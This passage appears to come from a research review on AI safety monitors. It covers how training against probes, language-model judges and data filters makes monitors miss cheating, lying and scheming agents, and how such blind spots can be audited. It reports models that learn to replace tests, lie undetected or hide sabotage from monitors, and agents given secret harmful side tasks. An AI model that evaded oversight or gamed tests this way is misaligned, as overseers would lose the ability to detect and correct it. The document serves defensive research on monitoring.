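Probes gave a more encouraging result. Penalties from a probe on layer 22 of the model shifted the internal activity there and somewhat at layer 18, but not at layer 9. Scores at layers 18 and 22 rose slightly. A probe elsewhere in the network might therefore remain useful, although it could still share the layer 22 probe's original blind spots.

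In July 2026, researchers tested more combinations by training Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat. They penalised it with one monitor and tracked several others. The monitors were two probes and two language models, one weaker and one stronger, which read either the code alone or both the code and the reasoning.

Training against the weaker language-model monitor also made that monitor worse at telling cheating from honest work when it read different parts of the response. The same training made the probes worse, and training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse. The stronger language model was hard to fool, and training against it made most of the other monitors better at detecting the difference. In one run against the weaker model, the AUC of a held-out monitor based on the stronger model fell from 0.996 to 0.810, while the other held-out monitors lost nearly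 all ability to tell cheating from honest work. The researchers used one model, one task and few runs per combination, and they could not predict which monitors would fail together.

They also found that a monitor's scores for cheating often fell but stayed above its scores for honest work. Lowering the threshold would let such a monitor catch cheating that it now misses. Cundy and Gleave saw the same pattern in the model that lied 93% of the time. Many of its lies scored below the threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them at the cost of more false alarms. But a team needs ground truth about the trained model's behaviour to learn that the threshold needs lowering.

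### Failures that a perfect filter would not prevent

A model trained on filtered data may misbehave for reasons other than the filter's blind spots. Wong and colleagues also screened the coding runs with ground truth, removing every response that met their definition of a hack. Four of the ten runs still ended in hacking.

Their definition covered only responses that successfully replaced the tests and lacked a correct solution. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, or that tried to replace the tests and failed, stayed in the training data. The model learned from them to replace tests. A broader definition might have prevented this, but a more accurate detector for the same definition could not have.

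The result also provides a baseline. If a team screened its training data with an ordinary judge and four in ten runs ended in hacking, the team would have no grounds for attributing the hacking to the judge's errors.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found a related effect in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They prompted a model to cheat on coding tasks, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions without the prompt. It then cheated more than before. They attribute this to the reasoning that came with the solutions, which discussed cheating more than usual even though the final code was honest. Their filter labelled the outcomes perfectly but left this reasoning in, and in this case a filter that read the reasoning might have removed some of it.

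In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues describe data that carried no visible trace of the behaviour. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

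The effect did not generally appear when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably contained no hidden message that a better reader could decode. Training on them seems to have moved the student's parameters towards the teacher's because both started from the same base model. Knowing which model produced the data would therefore help more than examining the data closely.

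In one experiment, researchers trained a new model on a reward-hacking model's responses after removing the hacks, and the new model still learned to hack. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using monitors in training, mentions subliminal learning as a possible explanation. Hacks that the filter missed could also explain the result.

A deployed monitor can help separate these explanations. If the model learned from positives that the filter missed, a monitor with the same blind spot will tend to miss the resulting behaviour too. If the model learned subliminally, the data contains nothing for a filter to find, but the behaviour can be obvious. For example, any monitor that reads the student's answers could notice that the student keeps naming owls.

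### Selecting once and optimising repeatedly

Using a detector to choose among finished models affects the result differently from training a model to satisfy it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates this with a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. In the example, a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

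In one example, 10 of 100 finished models are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass a test. If the developer discards failures and keeps the first model that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%. The example assumes that a small change to any failing model would make it pass, so training would mostly turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones.

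Selection avoids this only if the test's verdict has no effect on how the next model is made, which requires the developer to pick the next idea at random. In practice, developers try ideas similar to those that scored well, as MacDermott acknowledges, and each repetition brings the process a little closer to optimisation. The attempts may also share a flaw that makes many of them fail or pass for the same reason.

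Filtering an existing dataset once is selection in this sense, because the documents were written without regard to the filter. Screening during reinforcement learning also only discards examples, but Wong and colleagues applied it throughout 400 training steps, and after each step the model wrote new examples using what it had learned from those that passed. This repetition causes the drop in recall from 70% to 40% in the calculation at the start.

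After a developer has used a detector even once to select models, running it again gives no new information about the models that passed. Nine misaligned models passed MacDermott's test. If the developer then deployed the same test as a monitor, and its verdicts stayed the same, it would catch none of them. An independent monitor with a recall of 90% would catch about eight.

### The dispute over training on a monitor's verdicts

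Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping monitoring decorrelated from training, but accepts using the same techniques for monitoring and for checks before deployment. MacDermott's distinction supports treating these checks differently from training, because the model doesn't learn from them how to pass. But a check reused as a monitor would still miss the nine misaligned models it had already passed.

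The same document does not forbid training on signals from a model's internal activity, but says such a measure would need to be robust to optimisation. It adds that methods for interpreting a network are still very far from providing the confidence needed to certify a model as safe.

Others object to any training on such signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts this danger but still favours using some monitors in training. It argues that developers already reward answers that look good to a human or an AI judge, and that present models have turned out fairly well aligned. On this view, developers have to decide which signals to train on and which to hold back.

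The essay argues that strong and diverse signals may leave a model no easy way to misbehave undetected. Its best example is an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to succeed more often when it was trained against either a monitor that saw only the code or one that also saw the reasoning. When it was trained against both at once, it could not do so without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning. Cundy and Gleave's results at high recall also suggest this. The experiments with held-out judges are less encouraging, because monitors that look diverse may have the same weaknesses.

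How the rewards interact may also matter. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in the essay, found that reasoning became harder to monitor when the reward for it conflicted with the reward for the final answer. They predict no harm when the two rewards are unrelated, and an improvement when they agree. A penalty for reasoning about cheating is a harmful case because it conflicts with a reward that cheating can earn.

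One proposed compromise is to train against a fixed probe and then build a fresh one to check the finished model. Neel Nanda, whom the essay quotes, thinks this would probably work and is more worried about rebuilding the probe repeatedly during training. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their lie detector on the finished model's internal activity, the measured rate of undetected lies hardly changed. The fresh probe apparently had much the same blind spots as the old one, which had the same design, so a team might need a different kind of detector.

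*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes Bronson Schoen, who replies to Nanda that the argument depends on having a held-out detector that training has not compromised. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks the companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda answers that interpretability covers many tools, and if one kind of probe fails, others may still work.

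*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, shows what the disagreement turns on. The odds that a model is aligned once it has passed a test are the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and an aligned model is 9 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test makes every model pass, that ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no longer evidence of alignment. The developer is still better off if the training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if the test shapes a model's values early, before the model can fake a pass.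 There is not yet a good estimate of that gain for any real system.

The answer may also depend on the kind of misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than to training away scheming, and says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. People can often check careless work later and find out whether training on the monitor only hid the problem, but a scheming model gives them less chance to do so.

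Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained three models whose written reasoning had become less informative about their behaviour to make it more informative. This recovered most or all of what monitors had lost, and they propose adding such training as a stage after other training. It restores the connection between what a model writes and what it does, but would not help a monitor that cannot recognise a subtle falsification when it reads one.

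## How published pipelines filter the data that monitors learn from

A monitor can learn to recognise subtle falsifications only if some of them survive the filtering of its training data. Some developers give the filter information that the monitor will never have, and others keep only the examples that a similar model already gets right. None of the teams discussed here measured the correlation between their filter's errors and their monitor's, so their papers are best read as case reports of what developers do to their data and, sometimes, how the resulting scores changed.

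### Telling the filter what to look for

Storf and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to keep subtle cases. They built two synthetic datasets of 1,000 transcripts each, half scheming and half honest, and used them to choose prompts for their monitors. A separate pipeline generated each dataset, and both pipelines used a privileged verifier.

In the STRIDE pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole transcript at once from a scenario that specifies a setting, the user's task and, for the scheming half of the transcripts, a hidden objective. Claude Sonnet 4 rates how likely the transcript is to come from a real agent, and Gemini revises it until it scores at least 7 out of 10, which usually takes three or four rounds. Gemini then lists the messages that contain the misbehaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4 checks that the cited messages exist, that the agent pursued the intended objective covertly,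 and that the misbehaviour is serious. The team kept only transcripts with a perfect score on every criterion.

The other pipeline, Gloom, uses one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent with a hidden objective, another to simulate the computer the agent works on, and a third to judge the result. Its transcripts have a median length of about 21,800 tokens (word fragments), compared with 4,500 for STRIDE's, and the misbehaviour is more often spread over many steps. The judge can read the agent's instructions and scores each transcript on 26 qualities, but the filter relies mainly on whether the agent carried out the behaviour in those instructions.

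The verifier has an easier task than the monitor because it starts with the answer. The monitor receives only the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results. It has to detect an odd step among many ordinary ones and then judge whether the agent had an innocent reason for it.

Even so, a judge might reject a well-hidden example because the evidence looks weak. Gloom's prompt therefore tells the judge to count hidden behaviour as a valid example if it is "truly present", and not to mark a transcript down for stealth. An ordinary filter can follow the same advice, but without the agent's instructions it is much less likely to distinguish a subtle falsification from a failed generation.

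Research on mathematical proofs supports the idea that a model judges better when it is told where to look. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge attempted proofs of research-level problems. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it was given one suspected error at a time and asked whether that error invalidated the proof. That is a large gap for the same model, but the comparison isn't exact, because people labelled the proofs while another language model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the suspected errors.

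Checking whether a passage contains the target is simplest when the developers put it there themselves. To train a model that finds personal details in text, OpenAI (2026) inserted known details into passages and used automated checks to remove any passage that lacked its inserted detail. A program can do this by comparing strings, without having to recognise personal details. The checks also removed passages that contained other personal details, which presumably requires a detector. If that detector missed a detail, the passage would have stayed in the training data with the detail unlabelled.

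### Filters for realism, refusals and length

Storf and colleagues also filtered for properties they regard as unrelated to scheming, including realism. The realism check turned out to be closely related to scheming, because it led Gemini to remove the misbehaviour. The team's new instructions stopped that, but the check may still favour some kinds of misbehaviour over others. Misbehaviour that resembles ordinary work probably passes more easily than blatant misbehaviour, which would make the dataset harder for monitors. If Claude Sonnet 4 instead rates unfamiliar tricks as unrealistic, the dataset will lack the cases a monitor is likely to miss.

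Another filter removed transcripts that mention subjects such as chemical or biological weapons, because the models used as monitors might refuse to read them. When a monitor refuses a transcript, the team records a score of 5 out of 10. But a refusal is a failure of the monitor, and this filter removes the transcripts most likely to cause one. Anyone planning to monitor agents in a biology laboratory would not learn about such refusals from these datasets.

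Even a length limit, which uses no classifier, can remove hard cases. In one experiment, Storf and colleagues used the open model Kimi K2.6 as the monitor and dropped test transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens. This removed 676 of the 1,500 transcripts (45%) in SHADE-Arena, where agents do office work such as managing email and calendars, but no more than 5% in any of the four other settings. They acknowledge that the long transcripts were probably harder than average, so dropping them raised the scores.

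### Labels from running the code

For their main test set, Storf and colleagues checked what the agents had done to the computer. They used ControlArena, an open-source toolkit that runs agents in sandboxes where their commands execute, to collect 7,500 trajectories (records of complete runs), 1,500 in each of five settings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each supplied a third. Every agent had an ordinary task, and in half of the trajectories it also had a secret harmful side task. A fixed procedure then checked whether the agent had completed the side task. The team used only side tasks that it could check this way, because it considered language-model judges a source of bias.

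To get these labels, the team left out the roughly 49% of side-task runs in which the agent had not completed the task, so it probably discarded about 3,600 runs while collecting 3,750 positives. Some of the discarded runs must have been failed attempts, which a deployed monitor should catch before the agent tries again. Storf and colleagues suggest that such attempts could be useful as difficult examples if there were a reliable way to identify them.

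They scored the monitors by partial AUROC. An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Partial AUROC takes only the area where the false-positive rate is at most 20% and divides it by 0.20. This gives the monitor's average recall over that range, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1.

The team tried 45 combinations of three models and 15 prompts. The monitor selected on Gloom's transcripts scored 0.853 on the test set, and the one selected on STRIDE's scored 0.866. Refining the prompts further, by hand or automatically, produced only one significant improvement and sometimes made the monitors worse.

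An average recall of about 85% can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 2%, and 95% of positives at higher rates, would still average 0.855. A team that could investigate only 1% of harmless transcripts would catch nothing with it. The average also hides differences between settings. In the Kimi experiment, the monitor with the best prompt scored 0.99 in two settings, 0.94 in another, and 0.75 and 0.78 in the remaining two.

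No language model labelled the test set, so a blind spot shared by the verifier and the monitor cannot inflate the test scores. It could still have led the team to choose a worse prompt, but selecting on executed labels did no better than selecting on filtered synthetic transcripts. The team repeated the selection on 1,000 separate ControlArena trajectories, labelled by the same kind of executed check, and then refined the prompt by hand. The resulting monitor scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83).

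That is mildly reassuring about the privileged verifiers, but the experiment was a weak test of them. Choosing a prompt uses very little of the information in a dataset, and if all 45 combinations miss the same positives, no dataset can help select one that catches them. The 1,000 trajectories also covered only some of the five settings.

Storf and colleagues read the monitors' reasoning and found that monitors often missed agents that openly described a suspicious action but presented it as harmless, or that gave a plausible technical reason for it. A filter without privileged information would probably accept the same excuses and discard these transcripts as honest.

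Executed checks, too, are limited to misbehaviour that leaves a result a program can test, and the team deliberately chose side tasks that were clearly harmful. If an agent slants its advice to a user or leaves out an inconvenient fact, there may be no result to test. In those cases, a privileged verifier's judgement may be the best label available.

### What a privileged verifier cannot fix

Storf and colleagues give a sensible argument for privileged filtering, but they do not compare it with ordinary filtering. Their results therefore cannot show how many subtle transcripts privileged filtering saved, or whether it made any difference to the monitors.

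The arithmetic suggests that the difference could be large. For a monitor with 70% recall, raising the filter's recall from 70% to 95% lowers the highest possible measured recall from 100% to 74%. On this view, the remedy works mainly because the verifier misses fewer positives, and its remaining errors may be just as correlated with the monitor's as before.

They may well be, because the models overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged Gloom's transcripts, was also one of the three monitor models and the one Storf and colleagues recommend. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from the same developer, verified STRIDE's transcripts. A verifier's instructions may state that the agent used a longer averaging period to hide a fault, but if the verifier can't infer how averaging could do that, it may still find nothing wrong.

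Gloom has a more basic limit because the same model also generated the ideas for the misbehaviour. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 never generates a particular way to deceive a user, no transcript will contain it, and filtering can't add it. Using agents built on other models, as in the test set, only partly helps, because people still assigned those agents their side tasks.

Extra information can also make a verifier too willing to agree. A judge that has just read a description of subtle sabotage may see it in an innocent transcript. The tendency to approve can be strong, as Jain and colleagues' judges accepted most of the invalid comments. STRIDE's verifier must check that each cited message exists, which guards against invented evidence. But a message can exist without being evidence of sabotage, and the model that wrote the transcript also supplies the list of messages.

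A verifier that accepts duds as real falsifications makes a monitor look worse. Suppose a generator produces 800 real falsifications and 200 duds in which the agent was honest, and the monitor catches 560 of the real ones, or 70%. If the verifier drops 40 real ones that the monitor missed, measured recall rises to 560 out of 760, or 74%. If the verifier also keeps 60 duds, which the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, measured recall falls to 560 out of 820, or 68%. The two errors nearly cancel, so measured recall can be close to the true value even when some labels are wrong. A monitor trained on these transcripts would also learn to flag the honest agents in the 60 duds.

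Finally, both pipelines aim to keep only clear cases. Gloom's filter is meant to leave unambiguous examples, and STRIDE's perfect-score rule covers how serious the misbehaviour is. Storf and colleagues also wanted difficult examples, by which they meant serious misbehaviour that the agent hides well. An agent that slightly overstates its results or goes a little beyond its permissions falls outside their definition. That is reasonable for a study of scheming, but a deployed monitor will meet many such agents, and its scores on these datasets are weak evidence of how it will treat them.

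### Dropping what the judges or the model cannot recognise

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a paper from Apple, describes nearly the opposite filter. The researchers used up to a million synthetic examples to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe requests. Language models judged the examples, and the pipeline dropped any example labelled unsafe that they judged safe, however unsure they were, but dropped an example labelled safe only if they were confident it was unsafe. The judges had no special information about how each example was made, so this rule removes unsafe examples that language models find hard to recognise, along with mislabelled ones.

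The researchers also used the classifier's own errors to clean data. They trained it on a dataset, then removed any separate cluster of examples that it still got badly wrong. The table shows how this changed the classifier's scores on four public test sets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged requests that are unsafe. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures performance across all thresholds.

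| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ToxicChat | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

HarmBench contains only unsafe requests, so its F1 scores convert directly to recall, which rose from 73% to 98%. This is evidence that a classifier does not have to get worse when it learns only from examples it can already handle. Removing wrong labels apparently helped more than losing hard examples hurt. However, HarmBench cannot measure false alarms, and AUPR fell slightly on two of the other test sets. A public test set also would not show the harm from losing hard examples if it contained few requests of the kind that the cleaning removed.

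A classifier can have a high error on an example because the example is hard or because its label is wrong, and the error alone doesn't show which. The Apple researchers ran into this when they rewarded a generator for writing requests that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon began writing unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and safe requests when asked for unsafe ones, which raised the classifier's error by producing mislabeled examples rather than harder ones.

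In 2026, another team trained monitors to write out their reasoning before giving a score, and filtered the reasoning used for training. The transcripts came from STRIDE and Gloom, where they had already passed privileged verifiers, and from public datasets of sabotage and other agent behaviour. For each transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several explanations that weighed an innocent reading against a guilty one and ended in a score. If the score contradicted the label, Gemini tried again with guidance based on the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the explanations for evidence, balance and consistency, and the team kept the best one for each transcript if it was good enough.

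The hint given to Gemini works like a privileged verifier's instructions, because it points the model to a particular conclusion. But a transcript is used in this stage of training only if Gemini produces a convincing explanation of why the agent is guilty or innocent. This is hardest when the signs are faint, so subtle cases are probably the most likely to be filtered out. The hint could also lead Gemini to justify the label with weak evidence, which is presumably one reason for the separate judge.

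The team's best monitor, based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, still outperformed a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro on average across six datasets from outside the training data. Gemini had written the explanations the monitor was trained on, so training on filtered explanations doesn't have to limit a monitor to its teacher's overall level. The average score doesn't show whether the monitor also learned to catch the kinds of scheming that Gemini misses. Adding the datasets that differed most from STRIDE produced the largest gains, which suggests that variety in the training data mattered.

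### What agreement between judges can show

*From Procedures to Permissions* filtered a dataset for training agents, so any bad example the filter missed would be one for the agents to imitate. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, carried them out and judged the results. While carrying them out, it had a step-by-step procedure that listed the files and tools each helper agent needed, but it didn't see this procedure when judging. The judge could still check whether agents respected their permissions, but it had less evidence about whether those permissions were wider than necessary.

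The filter improved the trained model. When the researchers replaced it with a random selection of runs, the trained model completed 49.2% of its tasks instead of 56.6%. The precision of its file permissions, which measures how well it avoided granting unnecessary access, fell from 59.5% to 30.5%, below the untrained model's 35.4%. Many of the rejected runs must therefore have been bad examples.

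But neither this nor the 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol shows how many bad examples the filter kept. Two judges that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 90.5% of runs, but judges that are each right only 80% of the time would agree on 91% if they were both wrong on 15.5% of runs and each wrong alone on another 4.5%. The check cannot distinguish these cases, because no person or program established which verdicts were correct. It shows that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would have changed about one decision in eleven. A better check was possible for some of the faults. The judge found 129 runs in which an agent had broken the rules on protected files, and a log of every file access could have settled most of those cases without a language model.

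### Auditing training data with a reference answer

Nie and colleagues' work on proofs comes closest to a controlled test of privileged filtering. In their system, one model searches a proof for possible errors and another, the validator, decides whether each suspected error is real and serious. They trained the validator on examples of suspected errors. Every suspected error in a valid proof had to be a false alarm, but invalid proofs were harder to use because most of the errors a model suspects in them may still be imaginary or trivial.

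To sort the suspected errors, they gave an untrained copy of the validator the reference answer and, where available, the grading guidelines. The copy judged each error five times. They kept an error as a positive only if the copy judged it serious at least three times, and discarded the rest. The validator then trained without the reference answer, just as a monitor works without the agent's secret instructions.

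Nie and colleagues also removed easy examples, meaning those the untrained validator got right in all five attempts. The Apple team had discarded the examples its classifier got most badly wrong, assuming many had bad labels. Nie and colleagues could concentrate on examples their model got wrong because the reference answer gave them better reason to trust the labels.

To measure how much the audit helped, they trained another validator without it. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that the system rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

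| Test set | Invalid proofs | Untrained validator | Trained without audit | Trained with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 70.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The audit helped slightly on all three sets. On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, the 4.8-point gain amounts to about three proofs, and most of the improvement came from the training itself. On Hard2Verify, both trained validators did slightly worse than the untrained one. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model that searches for errors, because the validator can confirm only the errors that this model proposes.

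The experiment compares an audit with no audit. It doesn't include an audit by the same model without the reference answer, so it can't separate the value of the extra information from the value of checking labels in general. The audit also used the same model that the team went on to train. If that model could not recognise a serious error even when given the reference answer, the audit discarded the error and the validator was not trained on it.

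## Checks that can reveal a shared blind spot

If the team has kept a filter's discards, they are the first place to look for positives it missed. NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating synthetic data keeps rejected records, their scores and the checks they failed (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026, *NeMo Data Designer*). In one project, its users generated 300,000 database queries and rejected about 68% of them. Hardly anyone could label 200,000 discards by hand, but a random sample of a few hundred may be enough.

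### Labelling a sample of the discards

In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) audited a filter that checks synthetic pictures. In their pipeline, a language model writes a question, its answer and a description of a picture, and an image generator makes the picture. Gemini 3 Pro then decides whether the picture matches the answer, and the pipeline drops the example if it doesn't. The researchers judged by hand every picture in one complete run of 140 candidates.

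| | Picture is valid | Picture is invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter kept it | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Filter rejected it | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The filter discarded ten of the 109 valid pictures, or 9.2%. Someone who checked only the 100 pictures it kept would have found 99 valid and missed the ten it discarded. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 5% and 16%, and the audit covered only one run.

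Ten lost pictures are enough to start looking for a pattern. The paper's one example of a wrongly rejected picture shows a forklift facing the camera, and its one example of a wrongly accepted picture shows a sailboat pointing the wrong way. If the filter misjudged most of the ten because of which way an object faces, it would probably have a blind spot for direction.

Good results from training on the filtered data would not have revealed the loss. The researchers also used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, to filter its own training data, and the model still improved on all five tests of visual perception.

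Whoever labels the discards needs better evidence than the filter had. Most people can see which way a forklift is facing, but someone who reads only the pump transcripts may accept the agent's note about sensor errors, as the filter did. The labeller should either have the agent's secret instructions, as a privileged verifier does, or recompute the report from the raw readings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies audits of AI judges, points out that when human labels contain errors, a judge's measured recall describes its agreement with the humans rather than with the truth. A team that knows how often its labellers err can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the labellers and the judge err independently, which is false if the same excuses mislead both.

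A labelled sample of the discards also measures the monitor's recall on the discarded positives, which the kept data could not. In the earlier example with φ = 0.4, the filter discarded 300 positives and kept 700, of which the monitor caught 82%. If the filter also discarded 200 examples that weren't real positives and the team labels 100 of the 500 discards, it should find about 60 real positives and estimate that the filter lost 300. If the monitor flags 25 of those 60, its overall recall is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.42, or 70%. Chance variation in the 25 leaves a range of about 66% to 74%, compared with 57% to 87% before the audit.

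If the sample contains no real positives, the team can still put an upper limit on their share of the discards. If that share is p, a random sample of n discards contains no positives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. So if 300 randomly sampled discards include no real positives, the team can be 95% confident that positives make up less than about 1% of the discards.

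The recall implied by that 1% depends on how many transcripts the filter discarded. A filter that kept 700 positives and discarded 500 transcripts would have lost at most about five positives. If it had discarded 100,000, it could have lost 1,000, and its recall could be as low as 41%.

For a model dataset, the team should sample what the filter kept. In the earlier example, 60 of the 9,860 examples kept were bad, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in six.

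### Sampling deployed traffic

The same method requires much more labelling when positives are rare. Say a monitor reads a million transcripts from deployed agents, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. It flags 70 of these and 1% of the harmless transcripts. That leaves 30 positives among about 990,000 unflagged transcripts, so the team would have to label 33,000 of them on average to find one. A sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 9,900 missed positives, so the monitor's recall could be anything above 0.7%.

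Labelling errors also matter more when positives are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. When that share is 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content will report about as many false violations as real ones. Among the unflagged transcripts in the example, the same labeller would report about 33 false positives for every true positive, so someone would have to recheck each apparent miss.

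Pinterest has language models label the sample, which it says is more than ten times cheaper than human review. It also samples content with high risk scores more often and weights the results to correct for this. Even the lowest-scoring content has some chance of selection.

This saves less when the monitor has a blind spot. For example, the team might label 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 1,000 of the other 980,000. If 20 of the 30 missed positives have high scores, the team will find about two of them, and each will count as ten. The other ten are in the blind spot and have low scores, so the team has only about a 1% chance of finding any. The estimate is right on average only because, when the team does find one, it counts as 980.

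### Planting known positives

The team can avoid most of the labelling by planting known positives. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) added deliberate errors to data that people had extracted from documents, then had a language model check the data. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text. It caught none of the 40 entries swapped between rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support them. These entries came from only two kinds of swap, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate errors, but they suggest a blind spot for misplaced data.

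*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses a more systematic design that a monitoring team could copy. The researchers planted errors of defined types in research manuscripts. For example, they altered a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, or changed a claim that a method "performs comparably" to others to say that it consistently beats them. Because each error replaces known original text, there is no dispute about what is wrong.

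In the pump example, the team could take honest reports and falsify them in increasingly subtle ways, from overwriting a reading to choosing a longer averaging period. It would then run the filter and the monitor on every report and record which falsifications each one missed. The team would also recompute each report to confirm that the change makes a failing pump pass.

Comparing misses within one grade shows whether the detectors share a weakness beyond difficulty with subtle cases. In the earlier example, each detector misses 60% of the subtle falsifications. If the team plants 100 of these and the detectors' errors are independent within that group, about 36 will get past both detectors. If 55 get past both, something other than subtlety is making the detectors fail together, and the team can read those 55 reports to find out what it is.

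Like Gloom's transcripts, planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that a person or model thought of. The team also chooses how many examples of each kind to plant, so overall recall on the planted set is a poor guide to recall in deployment, where the mix will be different. Editing can also leave traces, such as reasoning that no longer matches the agent's altered report, which would make the planted cases easier to detect than real ones.

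### Estimating what both detectors missed

The method that statisticians apply to overlapping lists can also estimate how many positives two detectors both missed, provided both have read the unfiltered data. Biologists call it capture–recapture and use it to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which m have marks. If the second catch is representative, the marked share of that catch, m/n₂, should equal the marked share of the whole population, n₁/N. Therefore

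N ≈ n₁n₂/m

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that software engineers have long used the same method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, counting each inspector's findings as one catch. The paper uses Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives nearly the same answer when the counts are large.

The formula assumes that the detectors err independently. The table shows what happens if they don't, for 1,000 positives and two detectors with a recall of 0.7 each.

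| φ | Both find | Estimated total | Neither finds, estimated | Neither finds, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 1,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 532 | 921 | 53 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 574 | 854 | 28 | 174 |
| 1 | 700 | 700 | 0 | 300 |

As the correlation rises, the detectors miss more positives together, but the estimated number missed falls. At φ = 0.4, the estimate is 28 and the true number is 174. The method therefore fails when the detectors share a blind spot, which is the case the team is worried about.

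Results from real reviewers show the same problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two language models reviewed work that contained 150 known errors. Together they found 85, including 35 that both found. Their individual counts therefore add up to 120, and however these divide between the two models, the formula gives an estimate of at most 103 errors in total. That would leave at most 18 undetected, but the models missed 65.

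False alarms bias the estimate in the other direction. Biologists who identify animals by their DNA sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. They never record that animal again, so it raises n₁ or n₂ but not m. If each detector in the φ = 0.4 example also raised 50 unchecked false alarms, with none in common, the formula would give 980, which is close to the true total of 1,000 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel out.

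The method can work well if the second source fails for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from their logs. Each run replayed more than 300 recorded actions while two programs that forwarded log entries crashed together and restarted. The 95% interval calculated from the two logs alone contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The intervals were typically less than four actions wide, so their width did not reveal the error.

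Theodoro then compared the logs with the final state of the agents' environment, such as which records they had changed. This source missed about 40% of the actions, often because a later action had overwritten an earlier one. But it missed the actions that both logs had lost about as often as it missed the others, so it had the independence the formula needs. Theodoro also widened the interval to allow for losses in bursts. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, mostly in timing, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

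Even this better source can fail without warning. Theodoro simulated logs that lost more of the actions that the final state could not show. When that loss was a fifth higher, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, but the intervals were barely wider than before.

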